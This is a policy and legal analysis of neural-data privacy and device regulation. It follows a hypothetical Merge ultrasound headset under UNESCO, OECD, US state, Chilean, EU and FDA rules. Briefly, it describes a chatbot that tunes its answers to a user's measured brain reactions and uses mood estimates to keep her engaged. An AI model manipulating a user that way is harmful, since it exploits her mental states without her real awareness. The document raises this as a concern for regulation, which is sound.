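In the example, the company should ask the woman separately and clearly before it keeps her recording. UNESCO could not fine it for ignoring this advice. The Recommendation would affect the company only if a government turned it into law, or if investors and customers insisted on it. UNESCO says it is helping more than 80 countries turn its AI recommendation into law, so governments do sometimes act on such texts.

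### The European Group on Ethics on "neuro-AI"

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies independently advises the European Commission. Its statement of 8 September 2026, *Governing neuro-AI*, applies more directly to Merge's plans than UNESCO's text does because it focuses on combining brain technology with AI.

The group argues that regulators should look beyond individual devices and data to what it calls neuro-AI infrastructure, which includes the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that let companies collect and reuse brain data. In the example, the infrastructure would be the headset, the decoder, the chatbot and the store of recordings, even if different companies owned them.

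The statement is most specific about manipulation. The group warns that such systems might detect mental states a person has not expressed, keep adjusting to that person's reactions, and so gradually affect how they think. The chatbot could answer the woman, observe how her brain responded, and adjust its next answer to produce a stronger response. No single step would have to look like an attack on her free will, and she might have agreed to each one. The group acknowledges that many of these abilities are still unevenly developed, and says rules should be proportionate to both present and plausible future capabilities.

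ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the five recommendations:

1. Define and strengthen the protection of neural data, and of inferences from them, under European data protection law.
2. Ensure the responsible development of brain foundation models and similar systems.
3. Protect people from disproportionate control when others use their neural data, or inferences from them, in decisions with serious consequences.
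4. Build public bodies' capacity to govern the infrastructure in the public interest.
5. Check whether existing European rules are fit for neuro-AI.

The first recommendation covers inferences as well as recordings, as Ienca and Farahany have urged. The second concerns the final step in the example. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* describes a brain foundation model as a general-purpose AI system that developers train on large collections of brain data and then adapt to many tasks. The woman might agree to let her recording improve the decoder in her own headset without expecting it to help train a model that other companies use to detect depression.

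Consent from each user would not fully solve this problem, because a model trained on willing customers can also draw conclusions about people who never agreed. This is the best argument for the group's wider approach. The approach's weakness is that "infrastructure" covers so much that the Commission would still have to decide which company must do what. The Commission did not ask for the advice to become law automatically, and it can still reject it.

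### The OECD paper on neurodata

The OECD's paper of October 2026 pays more attention to how companies work. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, it includes a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms generally sort their data into four categories, which would apply to the headset roughly as follows:

| Category | Likely example |
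|---|---|
| Physiological data | The recording of the woman's brain activity |
| Inferred data | A conclusion that she is anxious |
| Ancillary data | A log of when she used the headset |
| Non-physiological data | Her name and account details |

The decoded question is harder to classify. A model inferred it from her brain activity, but once it reaches the chatbot it looks like any other message. If a company applied strict protection only to physiological data, her question about depression could get very little protection. Most of the firms told the OECD that they wanted clearer rules for classifying neural data.

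The paper makes five recommendations to governments. According to LaCasse, they include clearer rules on classification and on which company is responsible for the data, common technical standards, secure ways to share data, and more international cooperation. OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki said that a "one-size-fits-all approach isn't likely to be effective" for consumer devices, and that rules should depend on each product's context, purpose and risk. She also warned that AI is moving faster than regulators' guidance, and that systems that keep adapting face particular legal uncertainty. Merge's decoder would probably be one of these systems.

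This advice is more practical than a right to free will, but it limits companies less. If responsibility were clear, the woman would know whom to ask about her recording, but whether the company should have kept it would still be undecided. UNESCO's text gives firmer guidance on consent and manipulation.

Genser also noticed that the 16 firms in the OECD's findings reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The sample is small, but it suggests that even companies accustomed to regulation may have had little outside scrutiny of their data practices.

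### When the police want the recording

Even if a company keeps the woman's recording only to improve its decoder, the state could later ask for it. In a report dated 27 August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that courts could one day use brain signals from a gaming or wellness device as evidence, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). Genser told EFF that the UN's crime office and Interpol had started a project on possible police uses of neurotechnology.

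Ienca and Andorno had already found it difficult to apply the right not to incriminate oneself to brain scans. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes evidence that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as blood or documents seized under a warrant, from evidence that depends on it, such as answers to questions. They could not say with confidence which category brain scans fall into. A stored recording seems easier for the police to obtain than a new scan, because it already exists and the suspect does not have to do anything.

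Guterres recommends that governments prohibit the compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the justice system, including lie detection and attempts to read thoughts or memories. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) reports that he also wants consent to be explicit and revocable, neural data to receive the highest level of legal protection, and companies to check how their products affect human rights. His recommendations bind neither governments nor companies. If a company deleted the neural recording after decoding a user's question, it would have no recording to hand over.

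## Whether privacy laws would cover data from a Merge device

Privacy laws in several American states, Chile and the European Union are binding on companies, unlike advice from UNESCO and the UN secretary-general. None of these laws mentions ultrasound.

The example of the woman who silently asked whether her medicine was making her depressed can show how privacy laws would apply. Suppose she is healthy, bought an ultrasound BCI headset from Merge, and uses it at home without a doctor. The device sends its recordings to Merge, which decodes her question and estimates her mood. Merge then passes the recordings and the decoded text to an AI partner, which could be OpenAI.

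### Six American state laws

Five states had passed laws on neural data by July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Delaware became the sixth in September. Colorado, California, Connecticut and Delaware added neural data to the "sensitive" information in their general privacy laws. Montana extended its genetic privacy law to cover neural data, and Vermont passed a short declaration of rights.

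The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) came first, and it defines neural data as information from "the measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems" that a device can process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body. California's definition is similar but leaves out anything "inferred from nonneural information" (Spivack and Victory, *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*, 2025).

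Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only data from "measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system", according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year*. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Revising the Genetic Information Privacy Act* (2025) defines "neurotechnology data" to include "data associated with neural activity".

In the table, "opt-in" means a company needs consent before it processes the data, and "opt-out" means it can process the data until the consumer objects.

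| State and start date | What counts as neural data | Consent | Who is exempt | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous system activity | Opt-in | Companies with data on fewer than 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if they profit from selling data | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California, January 2025 | The same, except inferences from nonneural information | Opt-out, for some uses only | Companies below set levels of revenue and data trading | State authorities; consumers only after certain data breaches |
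| Montana, October 2025 | Data associated with neural activity, except its "downstream physical effects" | Opt-in, with separate consent for each named recipient | Companies that neither sell genetic tests nor handle genetic data | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Measurements of central nervous system activity | Opt-in | No minimum size for companies that process sensitive data | Attorney general |
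| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data; the law also covers inferences that reveal a sensitive category | Opt-in | Companies with data on fewer than 10,000 residents, or 5,000 if data sales bring in over 20% of revenue | Attorney general |
| Vermont, May 2026 | No definition | No rule | No rule | Nobody under the act itself |

### What consent would involve

Customers of today's headset makers often agree to everything by accepting one long document. But under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025), accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. Neither does an agreement that a company gets through "dark patterns", which are screens designed to undermine a person's choice. Colorado and Connecticut also require companies to assess the risks before they process neural data, according to Mathews and Kim (2026) in *When Thoughts Go Digital*.

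Montana's rules are the strictest as written. Merge would have to name its AI partner and get the woman's separate consent before sharing her data with it. Merge would need her consent again to sell the data or use them for marketing, and could not give them to an insurer or her employer unless she expressly agreed. She could withdraw her consent and have the data deleted. The police would generally need a warrant or a court-issued subpoena to obtain the data.

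California gives her less control. Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin write in Risk Management Magazine that she could tell Merge to use her neural data only as reasonably necessary for the service she requested. But Spivack and Victory point out that California's extra protection applies only when a company collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about a person. Estimating her mood would meet that condition, but decoding her question might not. California has also begun to regulate neural data in AI workplace surveillance (Morrison Foerster, *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, November 2026), but a rule for employers would not help someone who bought the device for herself.

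Vermont's law would help a Merge user least. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" and to protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. It does not define these terms, give companies any duties or offer victims a remedy. The version of the bill that Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reviewed in February would have let individuals sue, but the final act does not. A state advisory council has until 15 January 2027 to propose definitions and further protections.

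Vermont also passed a general privacy law in 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 2028 and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

### Whether blood flow counts as brain activity

Functional ultrasound tracks blood flow and does not detect neurons firing. Merge's lawyers could therefore argue that the device measures circulation, and that anything it reveals about the nervous system is an inference.

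The argument that a device measuring blood flow does not measure brain activity would probably fail in Colorado and Connecticut. Measurements can be indirect, as when a mercury thermometer measures temperature through the expansion of a liquid. EEG is indirect too, because it records voltages on the scalp after the skull has blurred them. If blood flow did not count, the laws would also exclude fMRI data, including the recordings used for the story decoder. Legislators who worried about devices that decode the brain are unlikely to have intended that. The argument would also be awkward for Merge to make in court if it had told customers that its product reads the brain.

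California's wording gives the company a better argument. The definition excludes inferences from "nonneural information", so if blood flow is nonneural, everything the decoder produces is excluded. California never defined "nonneural", as Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute* (2025) points out.

Montana did define it, and its definition may help Merge even more. The law excludes the "downstream physical effects" of activity in the nervous system, such as movement, breathing and widening pupils. Morrison Foerster gives the example of someone who wears an EEG headset during a memory test. The electrical signals would be neurotechnology data, but information about the person's sweating would not.

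A local rise in blood flow is also a physical effect of neural activity. But all of Montana's examples happen outside the brain, and its law was clearly meant to cover devices that record brain activity. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and no court in these states appears to have ruled on the question.

Molecular reporters would largely settle whether privacy laws cover the data, because they would make the activity of the neurons themselves visible to ultrasound. Until then, legislators could remove the doubt by adding a few words about blood flow to the laws' definitions.

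Ultrasound images also map the blood vessels, and this map might help identify a person. It shows anatomy rather than activity, so it might fall outside every definition of neural data in the table. Colorado would protect it as "biological data" only if someone used it, or intended to use it, for identification.

### Colorado's identification test

Colorado's privacy act could also exclude ordinary brain recordings that are not meant to identify anyone. Its list of sensitive data includes biological data but does not list neural data separately. The act defines biological data as certain data about the body "used or intended to be used" for identification, then states that biological data "includes neural data".

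Lawyers disagree about what this means. The Council of State Governments describes neural data as a subtype of biological data, which suggests that the identification test applies to both. If so, most BCI data would lose the extra protection, because a company does not need to identify anyone to move a cursor or decode a question. The law would still apply to a headset that used brain signals to identify its owner.

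Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* takes the other view, that the act covers neural data even if it is not used for identification. The act's wording supports this view. Its definition of biological data already refers to "neural properties", so the extra sentence about neural data would add almost nothing if neural data also had to be used for identification. The act's introduction also lists biological data and neural data separately, as two kinds of data that legislators wanted to treat as sensitive.

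The legislators also found that neural data always contain information that "may link" them to an individual. This helps explain why they wanted to protect all neural data, but it does not satisfy the test by itself, because data that can identify someone are not necessarily used to do so. Hunton's reading is more convincing, but a company with a lot to lose could still ask a court to adopt the narrower one. If the court agreed, the woman's recording would be ordinary personal data. She could opt out of its sale, but Merge would not need her consent before processing it.

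### Decoded text and inferred moods

The recording is the easiest part of the woman's data to classify. Her decoded question is harder because, although it comes from a measurement of her brain, a decoder has processed that measurement and a language model may have supplied some of the words. Colorado's phrase "information that is generated by" a measurement seems broad enough to include the decoded question. California's definition excludes inferences from nonneural information, which implies that inferences from neural information can count as neural data.

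Connecticut's law is less clear about information derived from neural data. Wyrick Robbins' *Connecting the Dots* reports that the state now protects "information derived from" genetic or biometric data. Legislators did not use those words for neural data, so a company could argue that the omission was deliberate.

None of these definitions ends the protection when the data reach another company. But an AI partner that received only the text might be unable to tell the decoded question from a typed one. Merge would have to label it and require the partner to treat it as neural data. Even then, the law would do little to limit what an AI system could learn from it. In Truthout's *States Pass Neural Privacy Laws to Protect Brain Data Collected by Devices*, Sean Pauzauskie, the Neurorights Foundation's medical director, says the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect neural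 data, not to regulate the AI that might use them.

Connecticut's rules on consumer health data give separate protection to some inferred moods. They cover personal data that a company uses to identify someone's mental health condition or status, so they would apply if Merge labelled the woman as depressed, but probably not if it recorded that she was bored.

Delaware's new law goes further, treating inferences as sensitive when companies use them "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). McDermott Will & Schulte's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* (2026) explains that these categories include mental health treatment and status. Merge would therefore need consent to label the woman as depressed, whether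 it based the label on her brain activity or her messages. Advertisers would probably pay to know that an advertisement had held her attention, but that inference might not count as sensitive.

Delaware would also regulate the transfer to the AI partner. Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* explains that Merge would have to check the partner's privacy practices and limit by contract what the partner could do with the data. Merge could sell the woman's sensitive data only if she had consented and the sale was strictly necessary for a product she had requested. She could also ask which companies had received her data, but this right does not cover pseudonymous data. A company that stored her recordings under a code, as Emotiv does after a customer closes an account, might not have to tell her.

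### Companies that are too small

Merge has no customers, and several of these laws would not apply to it until it had a large number. Colorado has about 6 million of the 340 million people in the United States, so if Merge's customers were spread evenly across the country, it would need about 5.7 million of them to have 100,000 in Colorado.

Delaware's threshold is 10,000, which its governor called the lowest in the nation. About one American in 320 lives there, so on the same assumption Merge would still need about 3.2 million customers nationwide to reach it. Merge could reach either threshold sooner, because the laws count everyone whose personal data a company handles, including people who use its app or website without buying a device.

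California's main threshold is annual revenue of about $27 million. The $252 million that Merge raised from investors does not count as revenue.

Connecticut's revised law closes this gap by covering companies that process sensitive data, with an exception for payments, regardless of how many customers they have. One customer in Connecticut could be enough to bring Merge under the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* describes this threshold as unique.

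Montana's law has no minimum size either, but its duties apply only to an "entity" that sells genetic tests or handles genetic data. Legislators added neurotechnology data to the duties without adding neurotechnology companies to the definition of an entity, so the law might not cover a maker of ordinary ultrasound headsets. Merge might handle genetic data, and so be covered, if it used gene therapy to deliver its molecular reporters and tested whether customers' cells had taken up the gene.

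An AI partner as large as OpenAI would easily pass the thresholds in Colorado, California and Delaware because of its existing users. The laws could therefore apply to the partner while Merge, which made the recording, remained exempt. If Merge later sent only decoded text, the partner would still be subject to the laws but could argue that the text was not neural data.

Even where the law applied to both companies, the woman could rarely enforce it herself. State officials would have to decide to pursue her complaint. By contrast, Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lets individuals sue and has led to major settlements, according to Biometric Update's *Delaware enacts wide data privacy law without consumer right to sue*. Two Illinois bills that Cooley reviewed in February 2026 would also give individuals a right to sue over neural data.

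### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In Chile, a customer has already sued a headset maker and won. In October 2021, Chile amended the part of its constitution that protects physical and mental integrity. The new text requires scientific and technological development to serve people, and requires legislators to give special protection to brain activity and information derived from it. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* calls the amendment the world's first effort to create a brain rights regime. Yuste helped write the provision, and Senator Guido Girardi was one of its main supporters.

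Girardi later bought an Emotiv Insight, a consumer EEG headset, and accepted the company's terms when he set up an account. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them with his free licence. He asked the courts to protect his constitutional rights, arguing that the storage exposed him to risks such as hacking, re-identification and commercial use of his brain data. Emotiv replied that he had agreed to its terms and that it removed identifying details before using customers' data for research.

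A lower court rejected his claim. In August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and ordered Emotiv to erase his data, according to Spichak in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*. The court held that Emotiv needed express consent to use the recordings for research, even if they did not carry his name. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

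Supporters called the ruling a landmark for neurorights, but Chilean lawyers dispute how much the amendment contributed to it. Danielle Zaror Miralles of the University of Chile and Pablo Contreras of the Central University of Chile consider the amendment irrelevant to the case because existing data protection law already supported deletion. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who runs the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, described concerns that the provision confused the roles of health authorities and data protection law. Yuste told Spichak that some criticism of neurorights was "poorly informed".

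The judgment does not settle this dispute, because the court relied on both the constitution and existing rules on consent and research. The case matters to Merge's customer mainly for its procedure, since Girardi could sue the company himself and did not have to prove that anyone had stolen or sold his recordings. The amendment would also suit an ultrasound device, because its wording, which covers information that "comes from" brain activity, includes changes in blood flow more clearly than Montana's definition does.

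Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties to a case, so the order did not require Emotiv to erase other customers' recordings. Deleting a recording also does not remove its effect on a decoder already trained on it.

### The European rules on health and biometric data

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not mention neural data, but it covers any information about an identifiable person. It would cover a recording in the woman's account whether or not blood flow counts as brain activity. It has no general exemption for small companies, and it applies to American firms that offer products to people in the European Union.

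Merge would need a legal basis for processing the recording, such as the woman's consent, and could collect only what its stated purposes required. If it had collected recordings to decode commands, it could not simply run a new depression detector on them years later.

Article 9 of the GDPR adds stricter rules for "special categories" of data, two of which could include brain recordings. A company cannot process such data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer BCI the most likely exception is explicit consent.

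Biometric data fall under Article 9 only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely, which resembles the narrower reading of Colorado's law. Article 9 would apply if the headset recognised its owner from a map of her blood vessels, but probably not if Merge used the map only to line up two images.

**Health data** are personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. Under the GDPR's introductory text, this includes information about someone's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever its source. A recording of blood flow in the brain fits that description fairly well, even if the person is healthy. Merge could reply that a recording used only to move a cursor reveals nothing about the user's health, and a regulator would then have to consider what else the recording contained.

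The inferred mood would be easier to classify because a label such as "probably depressed" concerns mental health. The woman would need protection even if the label were wrong.

Her decoded question would probably also count as health data under Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 can cover data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In 2024 it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers might have bought them for someone else. A question about whether a medicine is causing depression reveals at least as much. The AI partner would have to treat the question as health data whether the woman thought it or typed it, so the GDPR avoids much of the difficulty that American laws have with decoded text.

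Enforcement is a bigger problem. Human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that Europe already has laws against exploiting people's data, but that "it's very hard to take a tech company to court". The GDPR lets individuals complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, but both can take years. World is still appealing against an order the Bavarian authority issued in December 2024.

### Why American health privacy law may not apply

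The main health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to companies that handle patient data for them. If Merge sold a headset directly to a healthy adult, it would normally be none of these, so HIPAA would not normally cover the recordings, even if they revealed a lot about the buyer's health.

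Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) uses HIPAA as an example of how little protection most American privacy laws give neural data. Colorado's legislators similarly found that non-invasive devices outside medical settings "operate without regulation or data protection standards".

They also found that regulators typically treat devices requiring surgery as medical tools that produce health information. But surgery would not automatically put Merge under HIPAA. If the company sold an early device that sat beneath the skull, HIPAA would protect the hospital's records of the operation but might not protect recordings the device later sent straight to Merge, unless Merge was handling them for the hospital.

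Clinical trials can create the same split, because HIPAA usually applies to the hospital that runs a trial but not to the company that sponsors it. Research rules and consent forms give participants other protections, but these may not include a right to have their data deleted. Montana lets trial organisers withhold the rights to see and delete neurotechnology data if participants agree in writing. Merge's first users could therefore have less control over their recordings than later customers.

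The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could fill part of the gap. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its rule on notifying people of health data breaches is likely to apply to neural data, according to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. If Merge promised to keep recordings on the device and then sent them to OpenAI, the FTC would have an obvious case. Without such a promise, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which it judges case by case.

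### Whether to protect neural data or restrict their use

Many of these difficulties arise because legislators made neural data a separate category. In *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025), a lawyer at Cooley describes this as a decisive shift away from privacy laws that apply to every technology. Some scholars think the shift was a mistake.

Daniel Solove, an American privacy law professor, argues that protecting neural data is necessary but "far from sufficient". *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (Solove, October 2026) criticises definitions that leave out the peripheral nervous system. That omission would matter more to users of AlterEgo's wearable, which detects nerve and muscle signals in the face and throat, than to Merge's customers.

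His broader objection does apply to Merge. AI can learn a great deal about people's minds from data that have nothing to do with neurons. The woman's old ChatGPT conversations might reveal her depression more reliably than an ultrasound recording, and a law limited to neural data would not cover them.

Ienca and Farahany have a related concern that companies will comply with rules on raw recordings but sell the inferences drawn from them. Farahany told Spichak that biometric data deserve more protection whenever someone uses them to infer a mental state. The Transmitter's October 2026 article also favoured rules on use, but to avoid obstructing basic research. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) finds it unclear whether rules should target the data, the devices, the people who use or develop them, or the resulting harms.

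Supporters of a separate legal category for neural data compare it with genetic data. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* argues that brain information needs its own rules, as genetic information does, and that neither general privacy law nor a new human right is enough. The best reasons for separate rules come from Colorado's findings that users cannot choose which neural information to disclose and are unlikely to understand how much of it a company can decode now or later. People who send a saliva sample to a genetic testing company face a similar problem.

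Other arguments for the category depend on stronger claims about the technology. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste state in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices can infer inner language, emotion and sexual orientation from signals at the scalp. Experiments so far have not shown that a company could do this reliably with an ordinary customer. Protecting recordings still makes sense, because decoders may improve.

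A rule that covers a category of data is also easier to enforce when collection begins, because Merge would know when it switched on the sensor that it was collecting brain recordings. A rule against misuse works only if someone discovers the misuse, and an insurer is unlikely to tell the woman that it refused her because of a mood score.

Narrow laws may also be easier to pass. Colorado's bill passed 61 to 1 in the House and 34 to 0 in the Senate, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026), testimony for the Neurorights Foundation. By contrast, Biometric Update reported that Washington state legislators had failed three times to pass a data privacy law that would let individuals sue.

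Neither approach would protect all of the woman's information. A law that protects specific categories of data might not cover the decoded question and would not cover a diagnosis based on her typing, while a law that restricts only how data is used would let Merge accumulate recordings.

Legislators can combine the two approaches. Montana protects neurotechnology data as a category and restricts its disclosure to insurers and employers. Delaware protects neural data and sensitive inferences from other sources. A law that combined Delaware's approach to inferences with Connecticut's coverage of small companies would cover data from a Merge device better than any of the six laws, especially if it also mentioned blood flow. It could exempt studies that an ethics board has approved.

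Farahany also told Spichak that sensitive data should stay on the device that collects them. She and her colleagues want BCI developers to have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. Scientific American reports that this duty would apply to experimental as well as consumer devices. Both kinds of data law might miss a case in which Merge had valid consent to estimate the woman's mood and then used the estimate to keep her talking to a chatbot. A fiduciary duty could cover that case, though a judge would still have to decide what her best interests were.

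Farahany also chairs a committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. If states adopted a shared definition, the woman could move from Connecticut to Montana without risking the recording's legal protection.

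## How device and security rules would apply, and what stricter oversight would add

Privacy laws would limit what Merge could do with a customer's recordings, but in the United States it is mainly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that decides whether the company may test or sell the device. How closely the FDA examines a device depends on how it works, whether it enters the body and what the company says it is for. A patient in Merge's first trial would therefore probably get much stronger protection than someone who bought a later headset.

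### Testing on patients

If a surgeon had to place Merge's early device under the skull, the company would need an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to test an unapproved device on people. The FDA has 30 days to review the application and can refuse it. An ethics board must also approve the trial. For a scanner that stays outside the head, the company can usually start the study without applying to the FDA if the ethics board agrees that it poses no significant risk.

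The FDA also controls changes to a trial. Paradromics, whose implant turns intended speech into text, announced in October 2026 that the FDA had let it drop a requirement for participants to live within a four-hour drive of a trial site. In August, Shryock (2026) reported in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that participants could now connect their own phones, tablets and laptops through the company's software without separate FDA approval for each device. The FDA's oversight of these connections matters because phones and laptops are among the easiest places to copy decoded text.

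FDA approval to run a trial does not allow a company to sell its device. Neuralink said in November 2026 that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to market a device. More than 30 people have already taken part in Neuralink's studies, but the implant remains experimental, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

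Merge's molecular reporters would need a separate application. If Merge used a gene to deliver the proteins, the FDA would regulate the treatment as a gene therapy, and a different part of the agency would have to clear it for human testing. The FDA recommends that companies follow patients for up to five years after treatment with the most widely used viral carrier, and for up to 15 years if the carrier inserts itself into their DNA. Merge would then have to keep some medical records long after a participant had stopped using the device.

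The FDA's main concern is physical safety. A trial's consent form must tell participants how confidential their records will be, but FDA rules set no minimum level of confidentiality.

### Selling a medical version

To sell a high-risk device to patients, Merge would have to give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. A maker must also return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. New stimulation settings would probably need review, which partly addresses the worry that a company could alter a user's brain activity through an ordinary software update. The FDA can approve some changes in advance, which would help a company whose decoder keeps adapting.

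Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds security requirements. It has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a Bluetooth or USB connection as enough, so almost any BCI would qualify. The maker must:

- plan how it will find and fix weaknesses after the device goes on sale, and how outsiders can report them;
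- design and maintain the device and related systems, such as its update servers, so that there is reasonable assurance of their security;
- release regular updates, and fix critical weaknesses as soon as possible;
- give the FDA a list of the software components in the device, including open-source ones.

A competent review under these rules should catch a shared password like the one in the sleep mask. The rules would not stop the company from keeping or analysing recordings it had collected securely. They also cover only applications to sell a device, not to test one, so Merge's first patients would depend on the FDA and the ethics board to raise the issue of security during their safety reviews.

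### The wellness route for consumers

Merge could avoid most of these rules with a consumer product that qualifies for the FDA's "general wellness" policy. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, the agency does not intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is a medical device or complies with the rules for one. The maker need not submit the product for review, follow the FDA's manufacturing rules or report injuries. Section 524B would not apply either, because it takes effect when a company applies to sell a device. A headset sold under this policy could have a shared password, like the sleep mask's, without breaking the FDA's main security law.

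The FDA's general wellness policy covers a product only if the company intends it solely for general wellness, which includes relaxation, sleep and "mental acuity", and the product poses little risk. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA gives the example of a neurostimulation product that claims to improve memory, which it does not consider low-risk because of the electrical stimulation. Ultrasound that changes brain activity would almost certainly fail for a similar reason.

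A headset that only records has a better chance of qualifying under the 2026 policy, which accepts some non-invasive sensors that estimate bodily measurements and lets them show trends in stress or recovery. Such a product may suggest that the user see a professional, but it may not name a disease or describe a result as abnormal. Merge could therefore tell a customer that her stress had risen this month, but not that she was probably depressed. These restrictions mostly concern what the company claims and what the user sees, so they would do little to stop Merge from sending an advertiser a mood estimate that it kept on its servers and never showed the user.

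Ultrasound would still be harder to fit into the policy than EEG, because the FDA considers whether it already regulates products of the same type, and it regulates ultrasound scanners. The agency also strongly discourages using ultrasound to make keepsake images of unborn babies, which suggests it would not assume a scanner is harmless just because it isn't used for medical purposes.

Merge might argue that it doesn't need the wellness policy. The legal definition of a device covers products meant to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. A headset that only lets a healthy person send a question to ChatGPT arguably does neither. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could then regulate the headset, but it deals with hazards such as burns and has no general role in privacy. The FDA would still have some control because a separate law gives it authority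 over electronic products that emit ultrasound, whatever their purpose.

The policy can affect the market even though it is only guidance. *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), says that going straight to market can significantly affect a product's cost and launch date, and that the new version gives companies more leeway. A doctor quoted in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices* (Pratt, 2026) agreed that oversight had loosened, but thought the FDA was mostly formalizing how it already treated such products.

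### A device that needs engineered proteins

Under the current policy, a Merge device that relied on proteins added to the brain could not use the wellness route. The policy excludes biologics, which include gene therapies, and combination products, which join a biologic with a device. Selling the headset separately would not help, because FDA rules can treat separately packaged parts as one combination product if both are necessary and the company designs each to work with the other. Invasive delivery of the gene, by injection or surgery, would also rule the device out.

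The FDA could rewrite its guidance, as it did in January, but a gene therapy would still need a licence. To grant one, the agency would have to judge that the benefits outweighed the risks. It might well do so for someone who cannot speak, but is unlikely to for a healthy adult. The wellness route would therefore suit only a simpler product than the one Merge is working on.

Healthy people might still get the treatment. Once the FDA approves a therapy for patients, American doctors can generally prescribe it for other purposes, though the company is not allowed to promote those uses. A few willing clinics could create a small consumer market before any regulator had considered consumer use.

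### European rules and the gap for ultrasound

The European Union divides the same questions among several laws. The table shows how they would apply to a Merge product sold to healthy people.

| Law | Date of application | Relevance to a consumer ultrasound device |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2021; 22 June 2023 for brain stimulators with no medical purpose | Covers electrical and magnetic stimulators, but its wording leaves out ultrasound |
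| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | Requires the product to be safe, without approval before sale |
| AI Act, banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Bans seriously harmful manipulation by AI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting attacks; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Sets security requirements for connected products |

The EU's Medical Device Regulation treats certain products as medical devices even when they have no medical purpose, which at first seems to close the loophole that worries American critics. Its list of these products includes equipment for brain stimulation. The EU put such stimulators in its highest risk class, so an independent body must examine the evidence before they go on sale.

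But the list describes equipment that applies "electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields" through the skull. Ultrasound is a mechanical wave, so it is none of these. Read literally, the regulation would require an independent assessment of a weak electrical headband sold to gamers but not of an ultrasound headset that reaches much deeper into the brain. The gap would not matter if Merge claimed to treat depression, because its product would then be an ordinary medical device. The European Commission can add products to the list without a new law, so it could close the gap before Merge has a product to sell.

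The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products that the medical rules do not. It already requires manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a weakness in their product. From December 2027, manufacturers must also protect data from unauthorised access, provide security updates (usually for at least five years) and let users permanently delete their data. The law extends to remote processing that a product needs to function, so it would cover a Merge server that decoded customers' brain signals.

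It also requires manufacturers to process only the data a product needs for its intended purpose. This makes it broader than section 524B, which lets the company decide how much data to process. A consumer headset in Europe would therefore have to meet security requirements that an American wellness product can avoid.

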